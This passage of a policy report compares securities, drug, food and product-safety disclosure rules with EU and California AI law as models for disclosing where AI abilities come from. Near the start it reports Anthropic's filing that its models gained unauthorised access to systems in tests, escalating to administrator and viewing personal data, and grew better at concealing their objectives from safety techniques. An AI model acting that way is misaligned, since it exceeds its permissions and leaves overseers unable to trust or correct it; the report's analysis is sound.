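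On distillation, Zhou reports Anthropic's warning that outsiders have tried to copy its models, including by sending them large numbers of systematic queries. Rivals could then offer similar abilities at lower cost and without Anthropic's safety controls. The warning does not cover the teacher models that contributed to Claude, which affect shareholders less directly.

Anthropic is more specific about what its models have done. According to Mills, it disclosed that four of them gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, collected more credentials, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks. It also warned that abilities could improve faster than the company can develop safety measures. In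 *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, Nolan (2026) adds that the models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, which may make it harder to measure how well aligned they are.

An investor can use these facts to think about lawsuits, lost customers and insurance without knowing how training produced the behaviour. Nolan reports that Anthropic warns the insurance industry as a whole may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophe. But a regulator deciding whether the next model will behave the same way would need to know more about what caused the behaviour.

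Commentators disagree about how frank the filing is. Mills calls it unusually candid. Mowshowitz thinks it plays down the danger, because it mentions the risk of human extinction only briefly and in the passive voice, and treats most alignment problems as ordinary ones. Both could be right, since Mills is comparing the filing with other companies' prospectuses and Mowshowitz is comparing it with Anthropic's own public warnings. A month earlier, the commentary site The State of AI had pointed out that Anthropic would give plaintiffs a damaging admission if it used its safety staff's language, but that the staff's public statements would contradict the filing if it softened that language.

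SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, gives a clearer example of a company disclosing harm to outsiders as a financial risk to itself. In late 2025 and early 2026, xAI's model Grok produced sexualised images of women and children that spread on the social network X. The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) reports that SpaceX told investors that official inquiries could lead to lawsuits and the loss of access to some markets. Askhoma's *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* reports that SpaceX also listed Grok's "Spicy" mode, which allows sexual content, as a risk.

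Investors who asked SpaceX for more information about xAI also focused on money. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter in which SOC Investment Group asked whether xAI's assets had lost value that the accounts should recognise.

To fill this gap, the business scholar Bhaskar Chakravorti (2026) proposes a "Public Risk Statement" about harms to people other than investors in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. He writes that the filing mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of workers' skills. His other examples, which include a Dutch fraud algorithm and Kenyan workers who labelled toxic content, involved other organisations' systems, so their absence from Anthropic's prospectus isn't surprising. His legal point is stronger. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation,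 so its directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects. Delaware law already requires it to report periodically on how it has served those people.

### False claims about AI

In March 2024 the SEC brought its first cases over "AI washing", or false claims about using AI. It charged two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions (Fortune, 2024), which paid $400,000 in total to settle (Carrier Management, 2024). Delphia's false claim was partly about data. It had falsely told clients that it fed information about their spending and social media into a system that predicted share prices.

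The SEC's January 2025 case against Presto Automation concerned where a product's abilities came from. Presto, a listed company, sold a voice system that took orders at drive-through restaurants. The SEC found that Presto had not disclosed another firm's ownership and operation of the speech recognition in the first units Presto deployed. Presto then introduced its own version and claimed it removed the need for human order-takers, but people still helped with the great majority of orders. The SEC imposed no fine, citing Presto's cooperation and poor finances.

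In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged Albert Saniger, the founder of a shopping app called Nate, with fraud. They allege that he raised more than $42 million by claiming that AI completed users' purchases when workers in the Philippines and elsewhere were completing them by hand.

In each case the SEC could prove its claim from ordinary business records, such as supplier contracts and payments to workers. It would be much harder to prove that a developer had lied about which training data gave its model an ability. Private investors are also suing. *AI-Washing Liability* (Sneider, 2026) cites a Stanford database that had identified 53 AI-related class actions by mid-2025.

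The SEC mostly applies its general disclosure rules to AI. In December 2025 its Investor Advisory Committee recommended guidance under which companies would define what they mean by AI, describe how their boards oversee it, and report its material effects on their operations and products. The committee can't bind the SEC, whose chair, Paul Atkins, argued that companies don't need a special rule for each new technology. Even if the SEC adopted the recommendation in full, a company could comply without explaining where any model's abilities came from.

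### What would carry over to AI

The standard items would be the most useful part of securities law to copy. A developer that must state whether its training included tasks close to a dangerous ability can't omit the subject as easily as Anthropic and OpenAI do in their system cards. The mining study also suggests that companies behave differently when the same facts appear in a report with executives' names on it.

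Liability needs more care, because most claims about the origin of an ability are estimates. The safe harbour protects forecasts, but these claims are about what has already happened. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) offers a better model. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement isn't false just because it turns out to be wrong, but that it can mislead if the company omits important facts about how it formed that opinion. Under this rule, Anthropic could repeat in a prospectus that Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill "likely emerges" from general abilities, provided it believed this. But it could be liable if it had made no serious inquiry or had left out strong contrary evidence.

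System cards may come under securities law once a developer's shares trade. In a 1998 case about the drug company Carter-Wallace, a federal appeals court allowed investors to base a fraud claim on technical advertisements in medical journals, because market analysts might have read them. Analysts do read system cards. The risk of such claims could make system cards more accurate, but it might also lead developers to write less.

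Financial audits would only partly work for AI disclosures. An auditor could compare a developer's list of datasets, teacher models and training tasks with its internal records, much as accountants compare sales with bank statements. But nobody has agreed on how to measure a dataset's contribution to an ability, whereas accountants have had decades to agree on how to measure profit. The duty to report specific events within days suits AI better than an annual report does, since a new scaffold can change what a model does at any time.

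Securities law's materiality standard would not carry over. It depends on what a reasonable investor would want to know, and a severe danger to other people can fall short of it. Congress could require disclosures that don't depend on materiality, as it did for mines, but these requirements would still not cover developers that don't sell securities to the American public. The right to sue is just as narrow. If Anthropic concealed a dangerous ability, a shareholder who lost money because of the concealment could sue under Section 11 or Rule 10b-5, but a hospital that lost its patients' records to that ability could not.

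## What product safety law makes manufacturers disclose

Product safety law protects people whom securities law mostly leaves out: those who use a product and those it injures. It seldom relies on a single document. A drug company writes a label for doctors and patients, gives the regulator a much longer file, enters its trials in a public register, and reports harm that comes to light after sale. Food companies also keep records of where each batch came from. These layers have different readers:

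| Layer | Main reader | Example | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | User, or a professional advising the user | A drug's prescribing information | Everyone |
| Approval file | Regulator | Full trial reports and manufacturing details | The regulator, with part published later |
| Test register | Researchers and doctors | ClinicalTrials.gov | Everyone |
| Defect reports | Regulator, then owners | A carmaker's notice of a faulty part | The regulator first, then the public if there is a recall |
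| Tracing records | Outbreak investigators | Lot codes for lettuce | The company, and the regulator on request |

AI developers use the system card for several of these purposes at once, which may be one reason it is hundreds of pages long but contains little information about training.

### Drug labels and the approval file

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves the wording of a prescription drug's label, which covers the drug's approved uses, doses, warnings, side effects and main trial results. The label also has a section on how the drug works. If nobody knows, FDA rules require the company to say so. The label of levetiracetam, a common epilepsy drug, states that its precise mechanism is unknown. The FDA approved it because trials showed it reduced seizures.

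A drug's approval file contains the full trial reports and a detailed account of how the company makes the drug, but most of the manufacturing details stay secret. A supplier can also send the FDA a confidential "drug master file" on an ingredient without showing it to the company that buys the ingredient. An AI regulator could copy this arrangement for data vendors that don't want to show developers their methods.

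After approval, the FDA publishes its reviewers' reports with trade secrets removed. Erick Turner and colleagues (2008) used these reports to compare what companies had told the regulator about 12 antidepressants with what doctors could read in journals. The comparison works because, as *Effectiveness of antidepressants* explains, the FDA's files include every trial that a company registered as evidence for approval, whether or not the company later published it. There were 74 trials with 12,564 patients. The counts below come from the summary in *Reporting bias in medical research*:

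| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published as positive | Published as not positive | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

A doctor who read every published trial would have found that 48 of 51 (94%) were positive, but the FDA judged only 38 of 74 (51%) positive. The average benefit also looked 32% larger in the journals than in the FDA's data. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that the benefit in the FDA's data was 10% smaller than in print for fluoxetine (Prozac) and 41% smaller for nefazodone. The drugs still beat a placebo when Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, so selective publication had inflated a real effect.

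*The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* later extended the set to 105 trials. The FDA had judged 52 of them negative or questionable, and 25 of those were published. Ten of the 25 were reported as positive because the papers left out unfavourable outcomes or replaced the main outcome with a secondary one. Another five reported negative results but had abstracts that presented the treatment as effective. This left ten plainly negative papers among the 77 published.

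A system card is more like the journals than the file, because the developer chooses which results to publish. Even if every score is accurate, the selection could mislead readers.

### Registering tests before running them

Trial registers are meant to prevent this kind of selection. Under a 2007 US law, the sponsor of a drug trial, other than a small first-phase trial, generally has to register it on ClinicalTrials.gov within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. The entry names the main outcome in advance, so readers can see whether the sponsor later switched to a more favorable one. The sponsor generally has to report results within a year of last measuring that outcome.

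Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) reviewed 55 large trials of heart disease treatments, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 reported a significant benefit. Of the 25 published afterwards, when researchers registered their trials in advance, only 2 reported one. Registration may not explain the whole drop, since better standard treatment also makes it harder for a new drug to show an improvement.

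Antidepressant reporting has improved too. Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), in *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, found that companies had openly reported 11% of the negative trials of older drugs and still only 47% of those of newer ones.

Sponsors often miss the deadline for reporting trial results. Nicholas DeVito, Seb Bacon and Ben Goldacre (2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due and found that sponsors had reported results on time for 41% and, counting late reports, for 64%. The FDA could have fined late sponsors more than $10,000 a day but had not fined anyone.

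AI developers face the same temptation in a stronger form, because a benchmark run is much cheaper than a clinical trial. Suppose a developer tests a new model on 20 benchmarks and the model is really no better than the old one. If each test has a 5% chance of showing a significant improvement by luck, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one such result is:

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%

A developer that runs 20 benchmarks and publishes only the one that went well can report an impressive result without having improved its model. Readers can't correct for this unless they know about the other 19 tests.

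Before testing the final version of a model, developers could record in a register each benchmark, the scaffold, the number of attempts and which score will count as the main one. They could also enter any forecast of the model's abilities, to settle later arguments about whether an ability had surprised them. Engineers run benchmarks constantly during training, so registering every test would be impractical. Any duty to register tests would have to be limited to those that support a public claim or a decision to release the model.

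### Ingredient lists and lot codes

Food law is the closest parallel to disclosing where a model's capabilities come from, because it covers what goes into a product. US food labels list ingredients in descending order of weight, usually without amounts, and companies can group many of them under terms such as "spices" or "natural flavor". OpenAI's data table for GPT-3 was more informative than a food label, but a 2026 system card is less informative than one.

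A trace of peanut can kill someone with an allergy, so a law passed in 2004 has required food companies since 2006 to name the major allergens, even when they occur only inside a flavouring. Small amounts of training data can also do harm. The 6,000 coding tasks that made GPT-4o misbehave across unrelated subjects were a tiny part of everything it had trained on, and a list of its main data sources would have left them out. A useful ingredient list for AI would therefore name known hazards, however small their share.

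The allergen rules also had an effect Congress did not want. When sesame became a listed allergen in 2023, some US bakeries began adding it to products that had not contained it, because declaring sesame was easier than keeping it off the equipment. The labels were accurate, but people with a sesame allergy had fewer foods they could eat.

According to Shen and colleagues, the FDA took random samples of food products in 1994 and found that 48% misstated their vitamin A and C content. The FDA and the Department of Agriculture, which share responsibility for food labels, later stopped checking them by random sampling. Between 1998 and 2008, the FDA obtained only two court injunctions for misleading labels, in a market with hundreds of thousands of claims.

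Consumers can't sue under the federal food-labelling laws, though they sometimes can under state law. Competitors can sue over false advertising. The juice company POM Wonderful sued Coca-Cola over a drink sold as pomegranate and blueberry that contained 0.3% pomegranate juice. The Supreme Court let the case go ahead in 2014, but a jury sided with Coca-Cola two years later. Shen and colleagues describe the suit as successful, which is true only of the Supreme Court ruling.

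Any competent laboratory can measure vitamin content, so it is much easier to verify than the source of an AI model's ability. If regulators stopped checking vitamin content, they are unlikely to check training data without a budget and a legal duty to do so.

Under a 2002 US law, most food companies must keep tracing records that identify the immediate supplier and recipient of each food. A stricter FDA rule, finalised in 2022, adds lot codes for higher-risk foods such as leafy greens, soft cheese and nut butter. Companies covered by it must be able to give the FDA their records within 24 hours, but the FDA isn't due to enforce the rule before July 2028.

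Shoppers never see most of this information, but they benefit from it when something goes wrong. In November 2018, US health officials investigating an *E. coli* outbreak told the whole country to stop eating romaine lettuce because they couldn't yet tell which farms the contaminated lettuce came from. A decade earlier, salmonella in one company's peanut products led to recalls of more than 3,900 products made by about 360 firms. Many of those firms used the company's peanut paste as an ingredient, so their customers had no reason to know the supplier's name.

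### When ratings change behaviour

Restaurant grades are the standard example of a label that works, and the evidence that they reduce illness comes mainly from one study. In *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie (2003) compared Los Angeles County with the rest of California before and after the county introduced grade cards. Inspection scores rose, diners became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20%.

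Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader (2019) repeated the work with better data and found no good evidence that the grades had reduced illness. The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades came in, so hospital admissions would have dropped afterwards anyway. They applied the same test to neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading and found the same apparent effect.

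Their challenge does not rule out that the grades changed what diners and restaurants did. But Ho had already given reasons to doubt the grades themselves in *Fudging the Nudge* (2012), which covered more than 700,000 inspections in ten places. In San Diego, nearly every restaurant had an A. In New York, a restaurant's score on one inspection was a poor predictor of its score on the next. Diners may see an easy-to-read card when they are choosing where to eat, as they do in Los Angeles, and still learn little about the kitchen.

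Report cards for heart surgeons had worse results. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania began publishing death rates after bypass surgery, adjusted for how ill the patients were. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere. Operations shifted towards healthier patients, probably because surgeons could see risks that the adjustment missed and avoided patients who might raise their published death rates. The report cards also helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but on balance costs rose and patients had worse outcomes, especially the sickest. The paper limits this conclusion to the short run, since surgeons and the statistics might both improve.

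The states had published accurate death rates, and the harm came from what surgeons did to improve them. If an AI developer had to publish every dangerous ability it found, it could improve its record by testing less thoroughly. A rule that also specified which tests to run would make this harder.

### Reporting defects after sale

Tests before sale can't catch every hazard, so manufacturers also have to report those they discover later. A company that sells consumer products in the US must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of obtaining information that reasonably suggests a serious hazard, even if it hasn't proved the cause. In 2023, the exercise company Peloton agreed to pay $19 million, mainly for reporting a treadmill hazard too late. By the time it reported, it knew of more than 150 incidents in which the machine had pulled in people, pets or objects, one of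 which killed a child.

These reports are not automatically public. The law restricts what the commission can release about a named product and usually requires it to consult the manufacturer first. These limits encourage companies to report early, but they can leave customers using a product that the commission already has doubts about.

Once a carmaker decides that a vehicle has a safety defect, it has five working days to notify the regulator. A company can therefore delay the deadline by not deciding. After a series of deadly tyre failures, Congress passed a law in 2000 that also makes large carmakers submit regular counts of deaths, injuries, complaints and warranty claims, even if they see no defect. New AI incident reporting laws raise the same question of whether the duty to report should start when an event happens or when the company makes its own judgement about it.

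The General Motors ignition switch case shows why defect reports need good records of parts. The switch in some GM cars could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. In 2006 an engineer approved a stronger switch without changing the part number. Investigators at the company later saw that newer cars had fewer failures but couldn't work out why, because the records showed the same part. GM recalled about 2.6 million cars over the switch in 2014, and its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

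AI developers can create the same confusion by updating a model without changing its name. A hospital whose assistant has become less reliable needs to know whether the model, the scaffold or the hospital's own data changed.

### AI documentation in medicine

US health regulators already apply some of these ideas to AI. In late 2023, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which certifies software for electronic health records, finalised a rule on tools that make predictions about patients. An example is an alert that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The rule's definition covers technology that supports decisions using models that "derive relationships from training or example data" (HIMSS, *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet*, 2024).

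From January 2025, certified software that offered such a tool had to give its users 31 "source attributes". According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), these cover who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, the data it learned from, how the developer validated and will maintain it, and how well it performs. The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) describes this as the first federal transparency requirement for predictive AI in certified health records. The requirement applied widely, since certified software supports care at more than 96% of American hospitals, according to Health IT Answers' *HHS Finalizes Rule to Advance Health IT Interoperability and Algorithm Transparency*.

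The rule will have lasted less than two years. In December 2025, ONC proposed to drop the source attributes, which it calls the AI "model card" requirements, along with many other certification criteria. The final version, released in October 2026, cuts 14 of the 60 criteria, according to Vaidya (2026) in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, down from the 34 proposed in ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*. But it still removes all the model card requirements, as well as developers' duty to manage the risks of their predictive tools. It takes effect on December 28, 2026, according to GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*.

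ONC gave four reasons for proposing to drop the cards, which the California Department of Justice (2026) lists in a letter opposing the change. ONC said that clinicians lacked the time or training to use the cards, the expected savings had not appeared, other technology companies working in healthcare didn't have to produce them, and dropping them would encourage innovation. It also wrote that there was no public evidence of "a single doctor, nurse, or administrator" having opened, recorded or changed any attribute.

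This evidence is weaker than it sounds because the rule had been in force for less than a year, and the cards were inside hospitals' own software, where the public couldn't see who opened them. ONC could have asked software companies for usage figures. Its critics don't have such figures either. California cites a survey by the Coalition for Health AI in which about 90% of more than 150 respondents rated AI transparency as important. But those respondents were members of a group that promotes responsible AI, and their ratings don't show that they use the information disclosed.

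California's own inquiry, which began in 2022, is more persuasive. Many of the hospitals it asked about their algorithms replied that they relied on the vendor's assurance that a tool was fair and had little insight into how the vendor had built it. A large majority of public comments on the proposal opposed the removal, according to Nonalgorithmic, and some pointed out that the main readers were hospitals' purchasing, governance and safety teams, not clinicians at the bedside. ONC had counted the wrong readers, because someone who buys a tool for a whole hospital may read its card only once, but that reading can affect thousands of patients.

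The government estimates that the whole rule will save $1.55 billion. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, explains that this is the present value of saving $108.1 million a year forever, discounted at 7% a year. The estimate covers all the deleted criteria, so the model cards alone must cost less.

ONC also argued in the final rule that the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and for federal rules against discrimination. But many decision-support tools fall outside the FDA's review of medical devices. For devices that the FDA does review, the public sees only a short summary, and studies of these summaries have found large gaps:

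- *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 95.5% did not report the demographic characteristics of the patients studied, and 91.3% reported no assessment of bias.
- *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices authorised in 2024. Only 15.5% of the summaries reported race or ethnicity, and fewer than a fifth gave complete figures for how often the device correctly detected a condition and correctly ruled it out.
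- *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found reports of clinical performance studies for only about half of the devices approved by August 2024.

The FDA may have received more information than it published, as the first of these studies acknowledges, so the gaps could be in the public documents and not in what manufacturers submitted. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, suggest that a summary can contain plenty of technical and procedural detail but still give outsiders little basis for judging fairness. They present this as a hypothesis to be tested.

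Most AI devices reach the market because the maker shows that they are substantially equivalent to an earlier device, which the summary names. The regulator uses the earlier device as a point of comparison, but the new device's model may share no data or code with it. A hospital that assumed the new model was derived from the earlier device could look for shared flaws in the wrong products.

Checks after deployment can reveal what a card or a summary would not. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, is testing AI that helps decide in advance whether to pay for certain treatments. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. If the reviewers let all the AI's approvals stand, they approved 58% of the requests it had not. Medicare also sent compliance demands to four of its six AI vendors. The public learned of these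 demands because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, sued for the records.

### When tested effects are enough

Drug law seems to favour tests over explanations. If the FDA can approve a drug that nobody fully understands, the public could arguably rely on an AI model's test results and ignore where its abilities came from. This is right for many decisions. A hospital choosing a sepsis alert should care more about how many cases the alert catches on the hospital's own wards than about its training data. When Andrew Wong and colleagues (2021) tested a widely used sepsis model at a Michigan hospital system, it missed 67% of the patients with sepsis and performed well below the developer's figures. The hospital could decide whether to keep the model without knowing why it performed poorly.

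But the comparison is flawed, because capability provenance is closer to how a drug is made than to how it acts in the body. The closest thing in AI to a drug's action in the body is how a model's parameters produce an answer. A company can get a drug approved without knowing how it works, but it must be able to account for how it makes the drug.

The heparin scandal of 2008 shows why regulators want both. Heparin is a blood thinner made from pig intestines, and a cheaper substance had contaminated it somewhere in the Chinese supply chain. It behaved enough like heparin to pass the standard tests. The FDA received reports of as many as 81 deaths that may have been connected to the contamination. Investigators needed new laboratory methods to identify the contaminant and supply records to work out which products to recall.

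The meaning of an AI test result also depends on what the model was trained on. Unlike a patient's body in a clinical trial, a model can learn the answers beforehand, so information about train-test overlap should accompany the result even under a rule that covers only effects.

Drugs also have a limited list of approved uses, although doctors can prescribe them for others. A general-purpose model has no such list, so good results on the tested tasks are weaker evidence of how it will perform on others. Even for a tool with one purpose, a test can measure the wrong thing. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied an algorithm that hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. It predicted healthcare costs about equally well for Black and white patients, so a test of those predictions would have found little wrong. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white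 patients, so the algorithm gave them lower scores. The fault came from training the algorithm to predict cost as a stand-in for need, and a source attribute could have disclosed that choice in one line.

Knowing a component's origin matters most when someone finds a fault in it and needs to know which other products have the same fault. After airbags from the supplier Takata began to explode and throw metal at drivers, more than a dozen carmakers had to recall about 67 million of the airbags in the US. They could find the affected cars because they knew whose airbags they had installed. Cursor launched Composer 2 without saying that it was built on Kimi K2.5, so a customer who read a warning about Kimi K2.5 would have had no reason to think it applied to Composer 2. To act on such a warning, companies need the name and exact version of the base model and of any teacher model whose flaws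 could have been passed on. They don't need the training recipe, and food and drug law leave most of that kind of detail with the manufacturer and the regulator.

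## What AI law makes developers disclose

Like food and drug law, the EU AI Act of 2024 requires developers to give regulators more detail than the public. Developers of general-purpose AI models must publish a summary of their training data, keep a more detailed technical file for regulators, and give some of the same information to companies that build products on their models. In the US, California has a law on training data, and California, New York and Illinois have laws on severe risks. None of these laws requires a developer to tell the public which data or training produced a particular ability.

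### The EU's public summary

Article 53(1)(d) of the AI Act requires developers to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content they used for training. The European Commission issued the official form for this summary on July 24, 2025. The duty covers anyone who offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including developers of free, open-source models.

The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it can generate language and took more than 10²³ arithmetic operations to train. A common rule of thumb multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training tokens, then by six. For GPT-3, this gives:

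6 × 175 billion × 300 billion ≈ 3.2 × 10²³

Even GPT-3 would therefore need a summary if OpenAI released it in the EU today. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, developers have to publish the summary by the time they release the model. Developers of models that were on the EU market before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027.

The form has eight main parts:

| Part of the form | What developers have to publish | What they can leave out |
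|---|---|---|
| Amount of data | One of three ranges each for text, images, audio and video | The mix of sources |
| Public datasets | Names and links for large datasets, and a general description of the others | Names of smaller datasets |
| Licensed data | Whether they have licences from rights-holders, and for which kinds of data | Names of the rights-holders |
| Other private datasets | Names that are already public, and a general description of the others | Names that aren't public |
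| Crawled web pages | Crawlers, dates, types of website, and the top 10% of domains by amount of content | Individual pages and works, and all other domains |
| User data | Whether they used it, and which products it came from | How much they used |
| Synthetic data | Names of any models on the market that generated it, and some information about other models | What each model contributed |
| Processing | How they respected copyright opt-outs and removed illegal content | How they selected data to improve the model's abilities |

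Under the form's thresholds, a developer can leave out the source of an ability. A developer has to name a public dataset only if it makes up more than 3% of all the public data of its kind used in training. A developer that used 10 trillion tokens of public text could leave out the name of any dataset below 300 billion tokens, which is as much text as OpenAI used to train GPT-3. A collection of security research could be far smaller than that and still teach a model a good deal about breaking into computers. The list of domains has the same weakness, because it ranks websites by how much text the developer took from them.

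The Commission deliberately left out the link between training data and a model's abilities. In the section on data processing, developers describe how they removed illegal content, but the instructions exclude "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model". The Commission wanted to protect trade secrets, including how developers curate data and train their models, and to require detail only where people need it to exercise their legal rights. The law gives novelists a right to object to the copying of their books but gives no one a comparable right to know where a model's abilities came from.

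The summary covers every stage of training. It does not cover documents that a model looks up while running, unless the model learns from them, so it leaves out most of what a scaffold contributes.

### Teacher models and base models

The synthetic data section is the most useful part of the form for tracing where an ability came from. Developers have to name any model on the market that generated training examples or gave feedback during reinforcement learning. They don't have to name models they used only to clean or label data.

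If a teacher model isn't on the market, such as one a developer built for its own use, the developer only has to describe it in general terms. The developer has to describe the teacher's training data only if it knows what the data was, and only as far as rights-holders need the information or leaving it out would let the developer evade other parts of the form. A developer could therefore cover an unreleased teacher in one sentence of the summary, even if that teacher was the main source of the model's coding skill.

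Developers also have to name any model on the EU market that they modified to make their own. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for the result if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Cursor appears to be well above that threshold. By its own figures, it used about three times as much computing power on Composer 2 as went into the base model, Kimi K2.5. If Cursor offers Composer 2 in the EU, it would have to name Kimi K2.5.

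Cursor's summary would have to cover only the data that Cursor added. Readers would need Moonshot's summary for the rest, and if Moonshot hadn't published one, they couldn't trace the model any further back.

### What EU regulators can see

The technical file is much closer to an account of where a model's capabilities come from. Annex XI of the Act, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, lists what the file must contain. Developers must describe their training methods, their main design choices and the reasons for them, and "what the model is designed to optimise for". They must also report where the training, testing and validation data came from, how they obtained and selected it, and how much computing power and energy they used.

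Developers must keep this file and give it to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, when the office asks. They don't have to publish it. Developers of free, open-source models don't need to prepare one unless the model poses systemic risk.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Oliver and Bommasani, 2025) introduces a standard form for the file. Developers can voluntarily follow the code to show that they comply with the Act. Oliver and Bommasani led the working group behind its transparency chapter. The form marks whether each item is for the AI Office, national authorities or companies that build on the model, according to the law firm AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

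Those companies get less information. Annex XII, in the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, entitles them to information about the type and provenance of the data, the model's architecture and size, and the tools needed to integrate it, but not about the training methods or the reasons for design choices. A hospital that builds its own assistant on a model could therefore learn roughly what data the developer used, but not whether the developer trained the model on medical tasks. A hospital that buys a finished assistant isn't entitled to the Annex XII information.

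Developers have more duties if a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes this when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, about 30 times the estimate for GPT-3. The Commission is reviewing this threshold. Under Article 55, these developers have to test the model, protect it against theft, assess and reduce systemic risks, and report serious incidents "without undue delay". In their technical file, they also have to include test results and, where relevant, explain how the system's software components work together.

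Developers that follow the code's safety chapter send the AI Office a Model Report before release. It describes the model's capabilities and tendencies, how the developer trained it, and how it differs from the developer's earlier models. It is the only document in current law that describes a model's training alongside its capabilities, though the developer doesn't have to explain which parts of the training produced which capabilities. Under the code, developers must also publish a summary of the report, but only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

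Under the safety chapter, developers should also test a model with scaffolds, meaning tools and software, like those its users, or people trying to misuse it, are likely to have. The European Commission says a model's autonomy and use of tools can help determine whether it counts as a systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore see results that depend on a scaffold, but no rule requires developers to separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's.

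After a serious incident, the code calls for a root-cause analysis, including the factors that led the model to produce the harmful output. A developer could trace those factors to its training data, but the analysis happens after the harm, and the report goes to regulators.

### California's twelve items

California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems that developers have released or substantially modified since the start of 2022 and offer to the state's public. Developers have to post documentation on their own websites, including a summary of their datasets with at least these twelve items:

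1. the sources or owners of the datasets
2. how the datasets further the system's intended purpose
3. how many data points they contain, which can be a general range
4. what types of data points they contain
5. whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, or are entirely in the public domain
6. whether the developer bought or licensed them
7. whether they include personal information
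8. whether they include aggregate consumer information
9. whether the developer cleaned or changed them, and for what purpose
10. when the data was collected, and whether collection is continuing
11. when the developer first used the datasets
12. whether the developer used synthetic data generation.

The second item is closer to a question about abilities than anything on the EU's public form. A developer could answer it by explaining that it added programming exercises to improve debugging and translated textbooks to improve French. But the developer could also answer that all its data helps make a useful general-purpose assistant. That is probably true of every dataset used to train a general-purpose model, so readers would learn nothing from it.

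The law allows this because it requires only a "high-level summary" and doesn't define the phrase. It doesn't specify whether developers have to describe each dataset separately or can describe them all together. It also sets no boundaries for the "general ranges" in the third item, so two developers could choose ranges that readers can't compare. The EU's ranges are very wide, but every developer uses the same ones.

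California's law is also weaker on teacher models. Developers have to state whether they used synthetic data generation, but not which model produced the data. Explaining why they needed it is optional. The law's definition of synthetic data generation refers to using seed data to create artificial data with some of the same statistical characteristics. That fits a set of medical records expanded with artificial ones better than it fits a teacher model's answers to new questions, so a developer might argue that some distillation falls outside the definition.

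The law defines training to include testing and fine-tuning, so the summary should cover the data used for those too. But the twelve items don't include whether any test questions were also in the training data.

AB 2013 doesn't name an enforcer or set a penalty. California's attorney general could probably sue under the state's general law against unfair business practices, which also lets some people who have lost money sue. The EU, by comparison, puts one office in charge of its summary and sets a maximum fine. xAI has challenged AB 2013 in court.

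### State laws on severe risks

California's SB 53, also in force since January 2026, concerns what the most powerful models can do. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident has to involve weapons of mass destruction, a serious crime committed with no meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping its developer's or user's control. With each new frontier model, developers must also publish its intended uses, a summary of their assessment of catastrophic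 risk, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. They can include this information in a system card.

The law therefore requires developers to disclose evidence of a dangerous ability but not its source. Suppose a developer finds that its new model can help design a biological weapon. It has to summarise its assessment of that risk, but it doesn't have to disclose whether the ability came from biology papers, a teacher model or practice on laboratory tasks. A regulator that wants to know whether filtering the training data would remove the ability from the next model has to ask separately.

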